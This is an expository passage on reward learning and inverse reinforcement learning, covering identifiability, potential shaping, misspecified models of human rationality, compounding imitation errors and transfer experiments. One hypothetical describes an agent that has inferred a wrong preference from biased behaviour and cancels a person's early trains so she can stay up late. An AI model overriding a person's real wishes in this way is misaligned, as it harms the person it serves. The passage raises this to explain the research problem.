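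Zhang, Zhou and Cai also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped preference labels to test what each could memorize. The DPO-style model memorized the random labels completely, while the reward model with a separate scoring layer did no better than guessing. The two classes are therefore far from equivalent in practice, even when they share nearly all of their network, and the equality theorem doesn't apply to them. A class that cannot memorize noise has an advantage on noisy data, whether or not judging responses is simpler than producing them.

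That protection has limits. When 45% of the labels were wrong, offline DPO's win rate was 37.6%, while online DPO's fell to 11.3%. The reward model had become inaccurate, and each round of online training treated its outputs as correct. The intermediate method, which keeps the reward model's uncertainty, did best at 39.9%.

Other work gives more weight to the model's own samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that each update brings the policy closer to its target, so its next samples cover the relevant answers better and the next update has a smaller error. This would explain how samples can help without adding information about human preferences. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models trained on other models' answers became more accurate on answers of that kind, but training a policy against them did not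 improve it. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers did better. Training a small 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers brought no further gain for the policy, so a model may be too weak to learn judging even if judging is simpler in principle.

The gap may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compares offline DPO with online reinforcement learning for models that judge code. When the models had to pick the best of several programs, the online method led by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. The online method may have had information that DPO lacked, because the task uses rewards that a computer can check. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that a 10-point gap on small Pythia models would be as large on much larger ones.

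## What behaviour reveals about the objective behind it

Knowing what an expert would do in every situation that can arise is enough to imitate the expert in those situations, but not to identify the expert's objective. Many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, and further demonstrations of that behaviour cannot separate them.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if we exclude constant reward functions, which fit every policy, some simple changes to a reward function leave its optimal policies the same. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the scale of all returns but not their order. Under softened optimality, doubling the rewards might raise the expert's preference for one action from 73% to 88%, but a learner can detect the change in scale only if it knows how noisy the expert is.

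Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of changes in 1999, known as *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The agent receives an advance on entering a state and repays it on leaving. Over a whole run these terms cancel, apart from the first, so the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so its best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same everywhere.

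Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. They assume a soft-optimal expert and known dynamics. For any function $v$ on the states, the reward function

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes the expert's policy $\pi$ soft-optimal, with $\lambda$ setting the amount of softening, and no other reward functions do. Setting $v$ to zero gives a reward for acting as the expert acts, which is the copied habit again. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ entries. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so $n$ numbers remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same limit back to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

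A perfectly optimal expert reveals even less, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

### When the ambiguity matters

Often it doesn't matter which of these reward functions a learner picks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that a data source leaves about the reward function from the ambiguity that is acceptable for a given use. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the right result in that use.

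Most sources of data, including demonstrations from optimal or soft-optimal experts, reveal enough about the objective to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Comparisons by a judge who never errs are an exception. If such a judge ranks outcome A above B and B above C, we still can't tell whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. Comparisons reveal more when the judge errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. If she prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C, so B for certain is better. But Skalse and colleagues caution that the sizes of those gaps come entirely from the assumed pattern of errors.

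A change in the dynamics is a bigger problem. Suppose a button leads to cell A or cell B with equal probability. The expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward for pressing it. If that average is 0, arriving in A might be worth 50 and arriving in B −50, or the other way round. If the odds then shift to 51 to 49 in favour of A, the average becomes 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Larger rewards would give a larger difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments' dynamics differ, however slightly, a reward function that fits the first perfectly can have any average in the second.

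That theorem allows rewards to depend on the state an action leads to. If they depend only on the current state and the action, this particular freedom disappears, but some potential shaping remains, and it can be enough to make an agent choose the wrong actions.

### Swapped buttons in a five-cell corridor

A walker starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, and its goal is cell 5, at the right-hand end. The left button moves it one cell left and the right button moves it one cell right, unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. One reward function gives 1 for each step spent in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10 from cell 5 and 8.1 from cell 3.

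Another reward function sets the reward for each action equal to its *advantage*, the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, minus the best possible return. Pressing left in cell 3 delays the walker's arrival by two steps and cuts its return to 6.56, so the advantage is about −1.54.

| Cell | Reward for being there | Advantage of left-hand button | Advantage of right-hand button |
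|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.54 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, the best policy is to press the right-hand button in every cell. The advantage is the state reward after potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to the best possible return from each cell.

If the effects of the buttons are swapped, a new policy trained on the state reward presses the left-hand button twice and reaches cell 5. A new policy trained on the advantage reward presses the right-hand button, because that button still scores 0 and the left-hand button still scores less than 0. This policy moves to cell 1 and stays there.

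The shaped reward fails after the swap because the learner recorded it by button, so the advantage in the table has the buttons' old effects built into it. Potential shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics. If the learner had recorded the reward by move, with a penalty of 1.54 for going from cell 3 to cell 2 whichever button caused it, the reward would still have led to the best policy after the swap.

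### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to avoid learning the advantage by accident. In adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner's policy trains to fool it. The classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

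and developers can use $f$ as the learned reward. When training succeeds, the learner's policy matches the expert's and the classifier can only guess, so $D$ equals one half everywhere. Then $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which for a soft-optimal expert is the advantage (with $\lambda = 1$). An unrestricted version of the method therefore learns exactly the reward that fails when the buttons swap.

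The remedy is to split $f$ into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and developers keep only $g$, which cannot reward a button because it depends on nothing but the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant, provided that

- the true reward also depends only on the current state,
- the dynamics are deterministic,
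- training reaches its optimum, and
- every state is *linked* to every other.

Two states are linked if a single step from some third state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. All the states in the five-cell corridor are linked. For a lone knight on a chessboard, black squares are never linked to white ones, because every move takes the knight to a square of the opposite colour. A bonus for standing on black squares would therefore arrive on every second move whatever the knight did, and no one could tell from demonstrations whether the expert's reward included it. But an agent that had learned the bonus would stop on a black square as soon as the rules allowed it to pass.

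Fu and colleagues also state a version that doesn't assume deterministic dynamics, but the linking condition is too weak in that version. If every button sends the walker to a random cell, all cells are linked, yet the walker's choices still give no information about its objective.

The theorem covers the swapped buttons, and the method's experimental results in altered environments agree with it, but it does not cover the moved coin. The state in that corridor includes the coin's position, and no step leads from a layout with the coin on square 10 to one with the coin on square 1. The two kinds of layout are therefore not linked, and a reward for reaching the right-hand end still fits the demonstrations. More generally, demonstrations do not constrain the reward in states the expert never visits, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for continuous states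 and actions as well. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

Language models still face this half of the problem, because an unfamiliar prompt is much like a coin in a new place. They don't face the other half, the swapped button, because their dynamics never change.

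### Watching the expert in several environments

A learner can gather more varied evidence instead of restricting the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a learner able to choose the environment's dynamics needs only a few experiments to learn everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes how a learner can infer a person's private rewards from their choices. The person has a fixed private reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and the learner can add a known reward of its own to any task. The learner builds a task in which each state offers a choice between staying there for good and moving to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the private reward plus the added one must be at least 0. Each demonstration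 halves the range of possible private rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations determine them all to within 0.01, however many states there are.

Few people would agree to live in such an environment, so Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even one that an adversary chooses. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards and bases its policy on the reward at the centre. Each correction removes the part of the region that the demonstration contradicts. With $d$ unknown reward values, the learner needs at most $2d(d+1)\ln(4\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon)$ corrections, or about 1,060 for ten values and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It may never identify the reward. For example, if the same task keeps coming back, copying the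 first demonstration is enough.

More often, learners have to work with whatever variety already exists. Cao and colleagues proved that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward can be enough to identify it, up to a constant, if they face sufficiently different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a checkable condition for "sufficiently different". The two experts' policies give a system of linear equations for the state values, and with $|S|$ states the system's matrix must have rank $2|S|-1$. The five-cell corridor meets this condition if the learner sees the expert both before and after the buttons swap, because the rank is then 9 and only the constant remains unknown.

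Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. For example, sailors can't affect the wind, so one who enjoys a north wind and one who doesn't may sail in exactly the same way. This ambiguity needn't prevent transfer. In the paper's windy grid of 400 states, demonstrations from four experts under different winds were enough to plan optimally under any other mixture of winds. But if an agent had some control over the wind, the best policy would also depend on how the sailor feels about it.

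A reward fitted to several environments is guaranteed to work in a new one if and only if watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. The new environment can be very different from the old ones. In an investment model, experts who faced small random shocks to productivity provided enough evidence to plan for shocks at least fifteen times larger. This rule assumes the same states and actions everywhere, so it covers changed dynamics but not new states. Extending the reward to new states requires someone to choose features that old and new states share. In the investment model, researchers could identify the reward exactly from the experts' behaviour only after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

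### When the demonstrator is irrational

All these results concern experts who pursue their reward well, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what a learner can infer when it doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. They model a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

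If we don't know how well someone plans, their behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. A walker who always heads right may want to reach the right-hand end and plan well, or want to reach the left-hand end and plan as badly as possible. Watching her in other environments doesn't help, because the perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward behaves the same as the good one everywhere. The learner can't hedge between the possible reward functions either, since whatever is good under one is bad under its negative. For any policy the learner adopts, there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst loss that any policy could suffer.

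Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one does not. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains the policy also produces it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs are almost exactly as simple as the policy:

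- a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does.

An agent that optimized the second of these reward functions would merely copy the person. With the zero reward it could do anything, and with the third it would avoid everything the person does. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward in the correct pair also gives a pair that is about as simple as the original.

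Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is *more* complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify facts such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the easiest part of their case to dispute. If people's behaviour does come from wants and a biased way of acting on them, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain both, so specifying the correct pair would add almost nothing to its length. Even then, the correct pair would only tie with the absurd ones, and the sign-flipped pair would tie with them too.

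One could also object that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that in a contrived language the correct pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that any reasonable language can express steps such as reversing a sign in a few lines.

People do infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. Developers can still build them in. Assuming that people usually move towards what they want, for example, would rule out the perfectly bad planner. The Bradley-Terry model is also a normative assumption, since using it means assuming that raters tend to choose what they value. A bias towards simple reward functions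 can help a reward model only because the Bradley-Terry model has already fixed how scores lead to choices; if the planner were left open, the simplest reward function would be zero everywhere.

### Slightly wrong models of people

Any assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their reward will be wrong in places if it is simple enough to use. In his thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse asks whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. He writes that if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem "may be practically insurmountable". In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how far people's behaviour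 can depart from the standard models before the inference goes wrong.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can make large errors. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.98, and she is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps away. The later reward must be worth about 7.5 to her. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a value of about 2.7. Its errors about the discount factor and the reward cancel in the original choice, so its agent is indifferent too. But if the same reward were only ten steps away, she would give up an immediate reward of as much as 6.2 for it, while the agent would give up no more than 2.5.

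Demonstrations also give a poor estimate of how bad a rare action is. Under softened optimality, the inferred gap between two scores in a one-step choice is the logarithm of the odds (again with $\lambda = 1$). If a driver makes a dangerous turn once in a thousand opportunities, the gap is 6.9, and if she makes it once in a million, the gap is 13.8. The two policies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no ordinary set of demonstrations would distinguish them, yet the turn is twice as bad under one reward function as under the other.

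More data cannot correct a model that treats a bias as a preference. Take someone who wants to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until one o'clock on 18 nights out of 20. A model that assumes her mistakes are random will infer that she prefers to stay up, and each further night of data will strengthen that inference. A policy trained to imitate her evenings would reproduce those late nights. An agent that optimized the inferred reward might also cancel her early trains so that she could stay up.

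## Inverse reinforcement learning against copying, in familiar and changed environments

An inexact estimate of someone's objective is still useful if a policy trained on it behaves better than one trained to copy the person. Researchers have compared the two kinds of policy mostly in simulation, where they can score both against a true reward hidden from the learner. Some comparisons use the same environment as the demonstrations, while others change it and often let the agent train on the learned reward after the change.

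### How small copying errors add up

Even in an unchanged environment, a copied policy's mistakes can lead it into states that no demonstration covered, like the side room off the corridor with the coin. The resulting loss in performance can grow quickly with the length of the task.

Suppose a corridor takes 100 steps to walk and has a side room next to every square. At each step, the copied policy has a 0.001 probability of turning into a side room, where it wanders until time runs out. It wastes about 5 steps per run on average, compared with about 0.1 if it could step straight back into the corridor after a wrong turn. In a corridor of 200 steps it wastes about 19, nearly four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to make a wrong turn and each one wastes about twice as much time.

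In general, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at step $t$, measured on the states the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over $T$ steps. If no step can cost more than 1, then

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the policy stays in the expert's states until its first departure and can then lose at most 1 on each remaining step. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because in some problems the cost grows with the square of $T$.

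They also show that the growth is only linear when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose that after any single wrong action, the expert could take over and finish the task with an extra loss of at most $u$. A policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states it visits itself then has an extra loss of at most $uT\varepsilon$. A driver who drifts can usually steer back into the lane within seconds, so $u$ is small however long the journey.

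Ross and colleagues wanted a low error rate on the states the learner itself reached, so they let it act, asked the expert what she would have done in each of those states, added her answers to the data and refitted the policy. This method, DAgger, did better than earlier imitation methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. It never learns a reward function, so a learner can avoid compounding errors without one. But unlike plain copying and IRL, DAgger requires an expert who is available to answer questions.

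### Copying whole runs

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that copying from recorded demonstrations can also avoid the quadratic growth, provided that it maximizes log-likelihood, as SFT does. The simplest case follows from the finite-class bound. Suppose the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies. We can treat each complete demonstration as one example, and count a policy as wrong on it if the policy would depart from the expert at any step. Maximum likelihood returns a policy that fits all $n$ demonstrations. With probability $1-\delta$, its chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a new run is therefore at most $(\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. A departure costs at most $T$, so

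$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; T\,\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

When choosing among about a million policies, 370 demonstrations are enough to ensure with 99% confidence that the learned policy matches the expert from start to finish in 95% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. The bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, but stays constant if only the run's success matters.

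This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If a policy errs in 5% of runs and its errors are spread evenly over 100 steps, its error rate per step is about 0.05%. With a fixed number of demonstrations, that rate falls as runs get longer.

The result requires a policy class that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the policy needs a separate rule for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. The policy must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is feasible when actions are discrete, like the tokens of a text, but not when they are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel.

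### What practice contributes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary IRL as computationally demanding because it must repeatedly solve a hard reinforcement learning problem. Solving that problem also gives the agent practice at recovering from its own mistakes. So IRL usually differs from copying in that it searches only among policies that do well under some reward function and also gives the agent this practice.

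Comparing generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) with adversarial IRL helps separate the effect of learning a reward function from the effect of adversarial training. Both methods train a policy to fool a classifier, but GAIL does not produce a usable reward function.

In 2017, Fu and colleagues gave GAIL and adversarial IRL the same 50 demonstrations of four simulated control tasks and equal practice, then tested them in the environments where they had trained. For a four-legged "ant", GAIL scored 1,359, adversarial IRL 1,239 and the expert 1,538. For a running "half-cheetah", GAIL scored 1,643, adversarial IRL 1,840 and the expert 1,811. Fu and colleagues considered the difference between the methods negligible, so recovering a reward function brought no clear gain in a familiar environment.

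A narrower reward class could even hurt performance. When adversarial IRL could use only rewards that depend on the current state, its half-cheetah score fell to 892. One likely reason is that the task's true reward penalizes large actions, which a state-only reward can't do.

Standard control tasks also require very little generalization. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one sequence of expert actions in MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to reach its goal, and replayed it in 100 new runs. The average score was −104.9, better than the −110 at which researchers count the task as solved. In Hopper, another common test, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and repeated the expert's action. This scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536. A method that does well on such tasks may have only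 memorized what the expert did in each state.

### Continuous actions without practice

If the advantage of IRL comes largely from practice, it should shrink when IRL has only recordings to learn from. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a strong result of this kind for systems with continuous states and actions, such as a robot arm. The result holds even under favorable conditions, where the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic and the dynamics are smooth and stable, so the effect of a small disturbance decays exponentially.

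A learned policy is defined as simple if it is a smooth function of the current state, with at most some random noise that doesn't depend on the state. For some families of these problems, any method that learns only from recordings and returns a simple policy makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to the best achievable error on the expert's own states. This is far worse than quadratic growth. A deviation of 0.001 mm that grows by 10% at every step exceeds 13 mm after 100 steps.

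The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the recordings don't distinguish. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate both experts poorly. A simple policy that imitates well on the recorded states must destabilize one of the systems, where small errors then compound.

The bound depends on the policy a method returns, not on how the method found it, so it covers IRL without practice in the environment as well as copying. Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward function does not help. Knowing the dynamics helps, at least in principle, and so do demonstrations that cover the surrounding states densely enough. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone avoids exponential error in general.

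A learner can also escape by returning a more complicated policy than the expert's. One such policy commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without looking at the state in between, which roboticists call *action chunking*. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. In a simulation of a difficult stable system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain copying with a simple policy, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. (Applying no control at all eventually beat every learned policy, since the system settles by itself.)

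Simchowitz and colleagues call these complicated policies "improper" because they lie outside the expert's class of simple policies. Here, staying inside that class causes the failure, even though it contains the right answer. This contrasts with the argument for two-stage training, which is that staying inside a suitable class makes learning easier.

### Experts whom the learner cannot match

Except for the last step of the argument for chunking, all these results concern learners that could, in principle, behave as the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't match the expert's behavior. One of its examples is a self-driving car that doesn't recognize the hand gestures human drivers respond to.

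Suppose a police officer waves half the cars through a junction and stops the rest. A copied policy that can't see the officer learns to drive on at random half the time, so it drives against the signal on a quarter of its approaches. More demonstrations don't help, because the policy already reproduces the frequencies in the data. A learner that practises with a reward function can discover that driving on sometimes causes a crash while waiting only causes delay, so it can choose to wait. An objective helps here even if the environment doesn't change, because the learner has to make some mistakes and needs to know which are more harmful.

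Espinosa-Dice and colleagues set this up as a game between a policy and a reward function, like Syed and Schapire's. Earlier versions of the method restarted the agent from states in the demonstrations to reduce the practice it needed. That can backfire when the learner is less capable than the demonstrator. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it is better to restart from a wider set of states that covers where the best policy *available to the learner* would go, and suggest finding such states in recordings of less expert behaviour.

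They also prove that a learner that knows the dynamics can get by with few demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, if computing time doesn't matter. It works out which states and actions each policy in its class would produce, and selects a policy whose distribution is close to the demonstrated one. Its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\rVert_1$$

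plus a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Here $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. What plain copying lacks in this setting is information about the consequences of actions. Practice is one way to supply it, and a known model of the environment is another.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

A learned reward is more useful when the environment changes, because an agent can retrain with it without new demonstrations. Fu and colleagues tested this in 2017 with two tasks whose goals stayed the same between demonstration and test. In a maze, the demonstrator reached the goal by going round the left side of a wall, but the test moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right. In the other task, a simulated ant had learned to run forwards, and the test disabled and shrank two of its front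 legs.

After the environment changed, the IRL methods trained a new policy on the reward they had learned in the original environment. GAIL trained its policy only in the original environment. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Training after the change | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | Yes | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward may depend on actions | Yes | −31.2 | −41.4 |
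| GAIL policy | No | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | Yes | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The comparison with GAIL is unfair because only the IRL methods could be retrained in the new environment. The two kinds of learned reward can be compared fairly, since both were used for retraining. In the maze, the agent retrained on the action-dependent reward followed the old path into the wall and did no better than the frozen policy, so retraining alone was not enough. The state-only reward succeeded because it couldn't directly reward the expert's movements.

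Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. They redrew all the transition probabilities before the test. A new policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the action-dependent reward was barely better than random.

This is probably the clearest experimental support for restricting the reward class. The benefit depends on choosing the right restriction, though, and the same restriction lowered the half-cheetah score in the familiar environment. The restriction was also not enough by itself. An older adversarial method, which evaluates whole runs instead of single steps, scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant even with a state-only reward. That method had already learned poorly in the original tasks.

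### New targets for a robot arm

New starting positions and goals test a learned reward differently, because the agent has to rely on it in states that no demonstration covered. *BC-IRL*, a 2023 paper from Meta AI and Georgia Tech, argues that most IRL methods learn rewards that are high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. Such a reward gives no guidance to a new agent that starts far from those paths.

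Its remedy is to train the reward to make the policy imitate the expert, while the policy itself still learns by reinforcement learning. The method updates a policy using the current reward and measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's. It then calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward to shrink the gap.

The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. The targets lay in a cube with sides of 20 centimetres in the 100 demonstrations, and in cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 centimetres in the tests. Each learned reward was used to train a new policy from scratch on the new targets, while the transferred policies received no further training.

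| What moved to the new setting | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy trained | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Adversarial IRL reward, new policy trained | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy, frozen | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Adversarial IRL policy, frozen | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy, frozen | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Directly copied policy, frozen | 86% | 56% | 35% |

On the widest range of targets, a new policy trained with BC-IRL's reward succeeded more than twice as often as the copied policy, a gap of 41 percentage points. But only the new policy had practised on those targets. BC-IRL's frozen policy scored 48%, so 28 of the 41 points appeared only when the reward was used to train a new policy in the test setting. Among frozen policies, the fairest comparison is with GAIL, which had also practised in the original setting. BC-IRL led GAIL by 11 points, which is modest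 for an experiment with three random seeds, though it was ahead at every distance.

Training on a learned reward helps only as far as the reward remains informative. Adversarial IRL's reward was useful at 40 centimetres, but at 55 a policy trained on it did no better than a frozen copy of the expert.

An uninformative reward can still be correct. In a simpler task, where a point had to move to the centre of a plane, *BC-IRL* compared new policies trained from unfamiliar starting positions. After 5 million training steps, the average error was 0.04 with its own reward and 0.53 with adversarial IRL's. After 15 million steps, the adversarial IRL error fell to 0.08. Adversarial IRL's reward already had a peak near the right place, but the agent needed much longer to find it.

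Neither task reproduces the moved-coin problem. The robot arm's targets varied between demonstrations, so the data already distinguished reaching the target from reaching a fixed spot. Most of the gain also came from retraining. A language model normally isn't retrained before it answers an unfamiliar prompt, so its situation is closer to that of the frozen policies.

### Unseen mazes without retraining

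Gavenski and Rodrigues also tested frozen policies, in an environment called Labyrinth that they built to measure generalization. Each maze is a five-by-five grid, with the start in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. They used 100 mazes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, all with different walls. The agent sees a picture of the entire maze, so a policy that had learned to navigate could solve a new maze on the first attempt.

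None of the six imitation methods in the main comparison solved more than 5% of the test mazes. The method that reached 5% learns from observations without seeing the expert's actions. Direct copying solved 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes, GAIL solved 61% and 3%, and DAgger solved 57% and 4%. Methods that practised could do so only in the training mazes, where DAgger could also query the expert for the correct move.

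Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that supervised methods generalize better here than those related to IRL, because their more direct training signal improves how the network processes the image. But the test scores are too low and too close together to rank the methods with much confidence. Changing the network made a far bigger difference than changing the method. With a stronger image network and ten times as much training, direct copying solved every training maze and 53% of the test mazes, compared with 34% for longer training with the original network.

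This extra experiment covered only copying, so we can't tell whether GAIL would have gained as much. No method in the comparison learned a reward and then optimized it in the test mazes, which is where IRL should have an advantage. Still, changing the network and the length of training gained about 50 points, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods. How a policy extrapolates depends heavily on what its network can detect, however it was trained.

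### Training a second agent on the same reward

The transfer tests assume that a learned reward can at least train a new agent in the original environment. In *BC-IRL*'s experiments this was mostly true. New policies for the robot arm succeeded 100% of the time when trained on BC-IRL's reward and 96% of the time when trained on adversarial IRL's. In the point task, however, one older IRL method produced a policy that reached the goal almost perfectly, but a new policy trained on the method's finished reward, from the same starting positions, ended with an error of 2.07.

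McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this failure for rewards learned from comparisons. They first trained a reward model together with an agent, whose behaviour supplied the clips to compare. The labels came from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward, so they contained no human biases. They then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, using the same algorithm and environment. The experiment had no imitation baseline, so it tests the reliability of learned rewards but not their advantage over imitation.

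In the half-cheetah task, every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the amount the first agent practiced between rounds of comparisons varied. More practice made the first agent better but the new agent worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first agent fills the dataset with clips of good running, so the reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running but learns little about the clumsy early movements it must judge when training a new agent.

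They looked for the mechanism in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided into two rooms with a narrow gap between them. The true reward favoured staying in the inside room, and the first agent mostly stayed there, so the data contained little information about the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave unjustified high scores to squares in the outside room. Some new agents trained on such rewards did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero. Averaging the scores of five reward networks solved the problem in this grid, because the networks rarely gave spurious high scores to the same squares. In a smaller grid with a single goal, additional practice for the first agent didn't harm new agents in the same way.

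A learned reward can also train agents well for the wrong reason. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a network's output, to examine reward networks for grid games and Atari games. Some of the networks responded to features that merely accompanied success during training. The paper describes a change to one of the games that would cause an agent maximizing the learned reward to earn a true return of zero.

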